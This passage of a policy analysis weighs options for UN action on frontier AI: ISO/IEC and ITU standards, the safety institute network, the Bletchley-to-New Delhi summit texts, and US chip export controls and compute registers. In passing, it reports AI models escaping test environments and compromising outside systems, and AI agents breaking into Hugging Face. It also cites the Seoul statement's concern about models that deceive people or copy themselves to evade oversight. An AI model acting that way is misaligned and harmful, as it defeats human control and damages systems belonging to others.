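Members of the Network could also take their methods to an international standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI in which the American and Chinese national standards bodies take part. A draft becomes an ISO/IEC standard if two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither the American nor the Chinese body could block it alone.

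ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but legislators and government buyers often require companies to meet them. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. That duty applies to goods, so it may not cover an AI model sold as an online service.

Standards bodies can also help solve the problem of trust. Independent accreditors already use an ISO/IEC standard to check whether laboratories are competent, and accreditors in many countries recognize one another's decisions. AI testers could use the same system, so governments would not have to judge every foreign institute themselves.

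The main drawback is that an ISO/IEC standard commonly takes about three years to write, during which developers may replace their models several times. Definitions, report templates and rules for keeping logs would still be useful after that delay, but a particular set of cybersecurity tasks would be outdated because newer models would soon solve them all.

The ITU is an alternative within the UN system, and almost every state is a member. Its Study Group 21 works on benchmarking, and a workshop in Geneva on 8 July 2026 built on that work. Like an ISO/IEC standard, an ITU recommendation is voluntary unless a state writes it into law. Many developing countries are more comfortable working in the ITU than in a network of ten members, but its long experience is in telecommunications, not in testing for dangerous capabilities.

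At the ITU's summit in Geneva that week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, separately launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.

An open invitation may appeal to governments that the Network has never asked to join, but participants should ask who chooses which harms to test for, who runs the models and who can publish, as Adan and colleagues asked about the Network. The initiative might also produce a rival set of tests. Three friendly institutes using the same benchmarks got different results until they shared their code, and institutes in competing groups would be less willing to share theirs.

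### Admitting China's counterpart

The Network could instead admit the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing Chinese institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

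As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. That need not rule out membership, because Kenya and Canada belong to the Network and have no documented record of running models in its exercises. A more serious difficulty is that CnAISDA's exact relationship to the Chinese government is unclear. Other members could not be certain that it spoke for the officials who regulate Chinese developers, or that information they gave it would stay within the organization.

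Singer and colleagues also expected hawkish attitudes in China and the United States to make cooperation between the two difficult. China therefore looks unlikely to become a full member of the network while the United States belongs to it, and direct US–China talks on sharing test methods may achieve more.

A joint exercise would require less, because neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or a secret test. Australia, Singapore and Canada have run the Network's tests in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institution. CnAISDA's member institutions and the Network's members could run the same public prompts on the same downloadable models and compare results, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did with Llama. Both sides would learn whether their methods give similar results.

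### When more participants mean more leaks

Publishing tests for dangerous capabilities can be risky. Someone who reads the questions used to measure whether a model can help make a pathogen may learn which steps matter. Publication can also make a test unreliable, because a developer's next model may learn the answers in training, and its score may then not reflect its abilities. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as insights into jailbreaking.

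The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that hold a dataset. If each institute has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* institutes is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% for ten institutes and 86% for 193. The 1% is only an illustration, since real institutes differ greatly in their security.

So far, states have kept security testing of AI models at the national level. At the Network's founding meeting, the United States announced a task force to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. All of its members came from US agencies.

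Wider participation in testing is most useful where a leak would do the least harm. If a Kenyan official writes a test about a local phishing scheme, the evaluation improves, and a leak would tell criminals little they don't already know. Wider participation and secrecy conflict more sharply in weapons testing. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English might give partial instructions in Kiswahili, and a small group of English-speaking testers could miss this. An institute could clear a few native speakers individually and have them work at its secure site. That would catch more failures without sending the dataset abroad, although the speakers' governments would still depend on the institute for the results.

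Testers also have to keep the model contained. In 2026, some models escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. This led about 400 scientists from 34 countries to call for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, as reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The scientists want developers and testers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first. Every state could adopt such a standard without seeing hazardous test material, and states just starting to build an institute would need it most.

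## The Bletchley Declaration as a text China has already signed

The General Assembly could also simply repeat something that the main AI powers have already said. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. None of the other four candidates has both the American and Chinese governments behind it, so a sponsor could argue from their prior consent:

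1. The United States and China have both signed the Declaration.
2. Repeating a signed text asks no new concession of them.
3. The Assembly could therefore adopt it.

How far this argument goes depends on what the two governments agreed to, and on what they and others have accepted since.

### Much concern and few undertakings

Most of the Declaration describes AI and its risks. On frontier models, the Declaration states that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It adds that these models are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what they can do. It also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

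This is a statement about the world, and a government that accepts it takes on no duty, although it will find it awkward to deny the danger later. The only task that governments called urgent in this passage was to better understand the risks and possible responses to them.

The sentence on developers comes closer to a rule. It says that those who build frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. But the companies were not parties to the declaration, and the governments did not promise to require testing. They only "encourage" companies to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

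The undertakings concern cooperation. Governments used the verb "resolve" four times, to:

- work together inclusively, through existing international forums, on AI that is safe and supports the good of all;
- intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries, in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act";
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety;
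- sustain an inclusive global dialogue.

They also agreed to build national policies based on the risks, while accepting that their approaches might differ.

Much of this has since happened. The governments met again in 2024, an international group of scientists has published reports on AI safety, and the General Assembly has created its own Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. If the Assembly repeated these undertakings now, it would partly be asking for what already exists. The Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm is more useful to a sponsor, because resolution 78/265 contains nothing like it.

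### Who accepted which summit text

Governments have held three more summits in the series, each with its own text and its own list of supporters.

| Summit and text | Parties on the official list | China | United States | United Kingdom | Strongest wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
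| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | "severe risks", with two kinds described |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | "potential security aspects" |

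The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) drops the Bletchley Declaration's word "catastrophic" but is much more specific about the risks. It describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers recognized their role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks at home and in promoting credible outside evaluations.

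Brazil, China and Ireland attended Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the discussions, but gives no reason for China's absence from the list.

Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), as published by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists 58 countries. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives the French presidency's count of 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, including international bodies. In all three accounts, China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement said little about global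 governance. The participants did commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, so China has now signed a statement praising both, although it had not joined the Seoul ministerial text.

In New Delhi all three countries were again on the same list of endorsers, and Russia joined them. Three more countries endorsed the text within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organizations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). But the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Governments had found it "especially urgent" at Bletchley to deepen their understanding of the potential risks, whereas in New Delhi they agreed only that deepening their understanding of the "potential security aspects" "remains important". The British government accepted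 this text, though it had found the Paris text too thin a year earlier.

Eighteen countries and the European Union are on all four lists, but none of the United States, China and the United Kingdom is. The only texts that all three have agreed to are the first and the last, and the last contains no warning.

### Did more members weaken the text?

The table shows that between Seoul and New Delhi, the number of countries more than tripled and the language on severe risk disappeared. Wider participation may not explain the weaker text, because the hosts and several governments changed too. Britain's Conservative government had called its meeting an AI Safety Summit. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much of its attention to energy, jobs and AI in the public interest, and India made it the AI Impact Summit. Britain changed government in July 2024, and President Trump took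 office three weeks before the Paris meeting.

The change of host and the new American government explain the Paris text better than the addition of new countries does. The Paris list has 36 countries that were not at Bletchley, but 21 of them are EU member states, whose Union had agreed to the Declaration, and another, New Zealand, had joined it in the meantime. The other 14, including Norway, South Africa, Thailand and the Vatican, probably did not insist on removing a warning that China, India and Saudi Arabia had already accepted.

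New Delhi drew in far more countries that had accepted none of the earlier texts, so the fear of dilution is more plausible there, but the timing does not show whether it happened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, when the list of endorsing countries was still the placeholder "A, B, C". The final text differs from it only in small corrections. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out on a Saturday evening, a day later than expected, but it evidently lost no content during the delay. Either the drafters had anticipated what a broad group would accept, or they had settled it in earlier negotiations, or India had never wanted a text about catastrophic risk. One phrase, "industry-led voluntary measures", suits the Trump administration's preference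 for voluntary promises.

Comparing large and small groups at about the same time removes some of the difficulty. On the second day at Bletchley, with the same host, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, issued a separate statement with AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognized the importance of bringing governments and developers together on safety testing. Six months later, the same ten countries and the Union agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The smaller group was evidently a more natural place for practical work on testing.

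A sharper contrast came in September 2026, when 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the margins of the General Assembly, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reported. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland organized it. The leaders want mandatory safety tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and joint reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an international body that could verify compliance. They did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage.

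Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined this call seven months after endorsing the New Delhi text, which suggests that they had accepted that text's weaker wording to take part in a broad declaration. But these leaders chose to join a group formed around a demanding text, so strong wording was to be expected. They also had a new reason for concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

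The number of countries involved therefore explains little about how strong a text is. Ministers at Seoul agreed to sharper language than Bletchley's with almost the same number of countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Which countries take part probably matters more. A host that wants a particular power to join has to write something that power's current government will accept, and what is acceptable can change with an election.

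### What prior consent is worth

The first premise, that the United States and China signed, is loosely true. The official page lists the "countries represented", and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the Declaration. The Declaration has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, which a treaty normally has. The European Union treated the Paris text similarly, and the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member states approved it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

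A new government can therefore abandon such a commitment without formally withdrawing from it. The Biden administration agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The British government's page for the declaration still listed the United States when officials updated it in February 2025, but a sponsor cannot infer the Trump administration's views from that listing.

Those views are mixed on the danger of AI but much clearer on how to respond to it. The Tribune's opinion article noted that Trump was still calling the wider alarm about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he told NBC that both leaders were very concerned about the technology and favored at least minimal safeguards. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that, when asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. Yet he opposed global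 regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington might now accept much of what the Bletchley Declaration says about the risks but reject a UN resolution that built on it.

China's current language is closer to the Declaration. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An agreement on military AI would not help a resolution based on Bletchley,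 because the summit texts deal only with civilian uses (AI Action Summit, note to the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

The second premise, that the signatories lose nothing by repeating the commitments, is the weakest. A sponsor can point out that governments at Bletchley resolved to work through "existing international fora" and to bring in further countries, which fits the United Nations well. For the Trump administration, though, working through the UN would itself be a concession. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "in this forum and in others" must not drift toward global governance, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The organizers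 of the September call expected this objection. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer the new body to be part of the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone.

China may also have agreed in 2023 because the text required so little. Later that month it stayed out of a US-led declaration on military AI that 45 countries had joined. In the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on military use sees 45 countries join*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued that broad, generic discussions of AI rules give Beijing useful information and a better image as a responsible power. If he is right, China's consent at Bletchley is good evidence that it would accept the same general wording again, but poor evidence that it would accept anything more precise.

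A sponsor also cannot guarantee that the wording would stay the same. The 164 UN members that are not parties to the Declaration could propose amendments, and the United States and China would then have to consider language that neither had accepted. About half of the UN's members are on none of the four summit lists, and many of them would presumably ask for more on capacity-building, which the Declaration supports in general terms.

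The third premise, that the Assembly could adopt the text, is correct. It could do so even without prior consent from Washington and Beijing, because neither has a veto there. Their consent matters because they host most of the world's frontier developers. Voting against the resolution would be awkward for the United States, since critics could quote the same sentences from a declaration it had once accepted.

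### What a resolution would add

The useful part of Bletchley fits into two short paragraphs. The first would go in the preamble and the second among the operative paragraphs of a hypothetical resolution:

> *Recognizing* the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or not, from the most capable artificial intelligence models, through misuse or through a loss of human control,

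> *Affirms* that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for their safety, including through testing and evaluation before and after release;

Resolution 78/265 already encourages states to promote testing, and it covers the reporting of flaws and incidents in more detail than the Declaration does. But it treats AI systems largely alike. These paragraphs would single out the most capable models, place a heavier responsibility on their developers, and add loss of human control as a risk. A sponsor could also mention biotechnology and cybersecurity, as the Declaration does.

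On the five-property test, the main gain would be in reach, from 29 states and the European Union to as many as 193. Precision would remain low. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and sets no deadline except for a next meeting in 2024. The two paragraphs lack those phrases mainly because they contain no actions for states to take. A formal Assembly recommendation has more standing than a summit declaration but would still not bind anyone. Nobody monitors the Declaration, and nobody would monitor the resolution unless the Assembly asked for a report. Revision is less of a problem than for a technical code, because a general warning goes out of date slowly.

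Seoul's account of chemical and biological weapons and of models that evade oversight is more exact than Bletchley's, and substituting it would improve the text. But the United States accepted that language in 2024 and China did not, so a sponsor who used it could no longer argue that both powers had already agreed.

The value of repeating Bletchley would therefore lie in getting every government to accept that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, since it would create no new safety practice. States that want testing rules or an international body could then cite a finding of the whole UN membership instead of first arguing that the danger exists.

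## Why coalitions that control AI chips resist becoming universal

China's agreement makes the Bletchley Declaration more useful to a UN sponsor, but members of the coalitions that control AI chips cooperate largely to keep the most powerful chips away from Chinese companies. If China joined on equal terms, the controls would lose their main target. Some parts of chip control could still work without excluding any state, and how far those parts could spread depends on how the controls operate.

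### What the suppliers restrict

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the controls restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. In October 2023, BIS also began to count performance density (computing power relative to chip area) and stopped relying on the speed of connections between chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Suppliers could no longer escape the controls by slowing those connections. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors (Squire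 Patton Boggs, 2024).

Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so American officials also claim authority over foreign-made products that depend on US technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In 2023 it also restricted some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. BIS widened its own controls on chipmaking tools that October, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese rules.

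A few supplier states are enough to make the controls work because ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Most other UN members make no critical equipment that they could withhold. They matter to the controls mainly as places where chips can be resold or where Chinese companies can rent them.

### Allies who disagree

Even the supplier countries find it hard to agree. In April 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Allies would have 150 days to do so, with a possible extension of up to 90 more (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm US security, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict the foreign equipment. The bill also covers repairs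 and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese factories.

The Dutch government accepts export controls but wants to decide on them itself, case by case. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the U.S. bill "extremely unwise". The Netherlands also has a lot to lose, since ASML made roughly 30% of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026.

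A larger group, the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, already coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. But it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so one of the countries that chip controls target can block a new control.

### Licensed sales to China

The United States has moved away from refusing outright to let advanced chips be sold to China. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government charged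 a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. By then China was also keeping many of them out. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants the country's companies to use Chinese processors, had not allowed their import.

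The United States could loosen its chip export policy again. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell China its more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### The rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a January 2025 discussion, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

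BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, a day later than Tseng reported (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

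Suppose a data centre in Brazil rents 1,000 H100s, or about 16 million TPP, to a British firm that trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The chip supplier needs a licence even though the data centre's direct customer is British, because BIS counts computing power used on a Chinese company's behalf. The data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two linked sites. If it refuses to give the supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

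Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also widened the ordinary licensing system, which now works roughly as follows.

| Who receives the advanced chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country | Yes, anywhere in the world |
| Any buyer in about 40 countries under the older rules | Generally yes |
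| A buyer in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes, unless its headquarters or parent is in the United States and the required monthly reports are filed |
| A buyer in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless all the parties have prior approval |
| A data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries | Yes, except for computing used only to recommend products or content |
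| Most other buyers | No |

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The US Commerce Department said it could impose import restrictions and blacklist companies in response to countries that tolerate evasion.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

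The chip controls are national laws. Pax Silica is the diplomatic coalition around them, and it also deals with minerals, energy and transport. VOA (2026) names six founders in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, from the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение, lists seven, apparently including the United Kingdom. The founders' declaration encouraged partnership in areas from frontier models to mineral processing, and called for fewer "excessive dependencies" and new ties with trusted suppliers.

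Ten of Pax Silica's 24 signatories joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the European Union, according to Tanner and colleagues. The coalition could grow this quickly partly because its declaration is non-binding. The Netherlands was lobbying against the MATCH Act by November, so membership evidently does not commit a state to American export policy.

The United States and nine partners went further on 15 November by agreeing on what they want to protect. In the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full, sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if either of these is true:

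- its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants;
- its unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security.

The signatories did not define "hostile actors", list any chips or promise to refuse any sale. They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on security. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that US officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

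If all 193 UN members signed the declaration, the second condition would still make sense, since any government can fear thieves or terrorists. The first would be harder to apply, because every government that might be hostile would also be a participant. The signatories would have to limit "hostile actors" to criminals and armed groups, or decide which fellow members the term included.

American officials say they did not create Pax Silica to isolate any one country, while China objects to what it calls exclusive groupings. The American claim is plausible for the work on ports and minerals but much less so for chip controls, because BIS named China when explaining their purpose.

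Singapore signed the declaration on a Sunday, and the next day the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule requiring most buyers there to get a licence for advanced chips. The rule also put new conditions on sales to the United Arab Emirates, another signatory. So members of the coalition do not all have the same access to chips.

### The exclusion argument

The case against making these controls universal has four steps.

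1. The control works by denying something to a target.
2. Universal adoption needs the target's consent, or at least its acquiescence.
3. No target consents to its own denial.
4. So the coalition cannot become universal without changing its purpose.

The United Nations cannot impose binding chip restrictions on China without its consent, but it can impose them on some other states. A General Assembly majority could recommend, over China's objection, that states stop selling it chips, but the exporting states would be free to ignore this. Chinese companies would also still have whatever chips their own factories could make. In the Security Council, China and Russia can veto any binding decision against themselves. Weaker states have no veto, and the Council has imposed trade restrictions on North Korea without its consent.

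The third premise is too strong. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world's states agreed to do without nuclear weapons, partly because their rivals did the same and because they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A more accurate premise is that no powerful state accepts being denied a technology when it is the only one denied and gets nothing in return.

China has limited its own imports of H200 chips to help Chinese manufacturers, but it can reverse that decision whenever it likes. Accepting the American rules would leave the choice to the United States.

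### How well denial works

The first premise also assumes that denial works, and the evidence is mixed. The controls have made advanced chips harder for China to produce, but they have not stopped production. Chinese manufacturers, which lack EUV machines, bought more than $13 billion of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in China. Chinese engineers have used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more and produces fewer usable chips.

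Tighter controls might do more. According to IO+, output in Chinese factories would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Critics reply that Chinese companies could take apart and copy the machines they already own. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has argued that new restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has an obvious commercial reason to say so, but Beijing's preference for domestic chips gives his argument some support.

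Smuggling is harder to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. The best-known current case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, reports that US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Investigating one company cannot show how many chips reach China illegally.

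The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China would come to less than $10 billion a year at the pace of its last reported quarter. If Jefferies is right, these direct sales were a fraction of the trade passing through other countries. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, because it has other customers waiting for the chips.

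The large American lead in computing power fits the view that denying chips to rivals works, but does not prove it, because American companies were already far ahead when the export controls began.

### Versions that deny no state

Governments could use some of the same tools for other purposes that China might share. This is consistent with the exclusion argument, whose conclusion already allows for a change of purpose.

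The simplest universal commitment on chips would be a duty to keep large quantities of advanced chips from terrorists and criminals. Each state would require exporters to check their buyers, keep records and report thefts. States already have a similar duty under Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires them to control exports of materials for weapons of mass destruction.

But such a duty would do little about frontier AI. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a frontier model, and it can misuse an existing one with a few rented chips or an ordinary subscription. Most of the diversion that worries US officials involves commercial companies in China. If the Chinese government has authorized a company to buy chips, it would hardly agree to treat that company as a criminal.

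A register of large computing clusters would be more useful. Owners would report how many chips they have, who controls them and roughly where they are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American companies that use the exemption for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries must already report monthly on product, quantity, computing power, destination and ultimate parent company. A universal register could collect much the same information, provided that it covered clusters in Texas as well as Malaysia.

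The limit in the November rule would be low enough to catch any frontier developer. If each of 750 H100s sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they perform this many in a year:

750 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

This is just under 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Negotiators could set a much higher limit to spare universities and small companies and still find the clusters that matter most.

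Governments could check the register by comparing it with chipmakers' sales. If Nvidia had sold a million chips and owners could account for only 900,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 100,000. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would have to report their sales too, or the comparison would miss a growing share of the world's chips. Governments could also check power use at the largest sites, but 750 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, which officials could easily overlook.

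Governments could refuse to join a register of AI chip clusters even though it wouldn't restrict anyone's access to chips. The list would help a rival plan sabotage or estimate military capacity, and most of the entries would come from the United States and China. The two countries might accept a register that published national totals and gave exact locations only to inspectors. If the register left out military clusters, developers could move sensitive work to them.

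The most ambitious version would use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. The United States and China might promise, for example, that no developer would begin a training run above a certain size without an outside safety test. Verification could work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, so that the chip can sign messages nobody else can forge.
2. The chip exchanges signals with servers at known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.
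3. The chip keeps a signed record of how much work it does and which other chips it works with.
4. Inspectors add up the records and compare the total with what the developer has declared.

If only Washington could read the records or switch off chips in China, the same hardware would amount to an export control with better enforcement. Under an equal agreement, Chinese chips would need the same features, and each side would have to be able to examine the other's designs for hidden access. The H200 sales show that governments can route chips through a testing laboratory before they reach the customer. But those laboratories were all in the United States, and China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in an equal agreement.

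Engineers would also have to show that the records resist tampering by owners who have physical access to the chip and strong reasons to alter it. Chips without the features would remain in use for years, so inspectors would need other methods in the meantime. The United States and China would probably have to test such a system between themselves first, and other states that host large clusters could join later.

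### States that want more computing power

Many governments would judge any of these schemes by whether it helped them obtain chips. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the Global Dialogue by calling for guaranteed access for developing countries. Those countries would have little enthusiasm for a resolution that asked them to police chips they can barely afford. Russia has appealed to the same grievance by proposing a resolution against monopolization.

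The objection has some force against the current American rules. A US cloud company can bring advanced chips into Indonesia without a licence if the transactions are reported monthly, whereas an Indonesian company has to apply for one. Indonesia may get the computing power either way, but it has more control over a data centre that its own companies own. The UN's Scientific Panel similarly attributes the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence development as well as unequal access.

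The embargo list also includes countries that pose no plausible threat in frontier AI. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Haiti are on it. Few companies from these countries could afford to rent 750 H100s, yet they face the same licensing requirement as Chinese companies.

Exporters can sell AI chips to most UN members without a licence. BIS formally rescinded the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers and required licences far more widely. In most countries outside the current controls, the main obstacles are probably money, electricity and skilled staff. A universal agreement on chips would not remove these obstacles unless it also included funding.

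Some developing countries are seeking access by aligning themselves with Washington. At the June meeting of Pax Silica, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, more countries than belonged to the coalition. The American offer includes grants of up to $50 million for a system to certify and track shipments, beginning with Panama's ports and customs.

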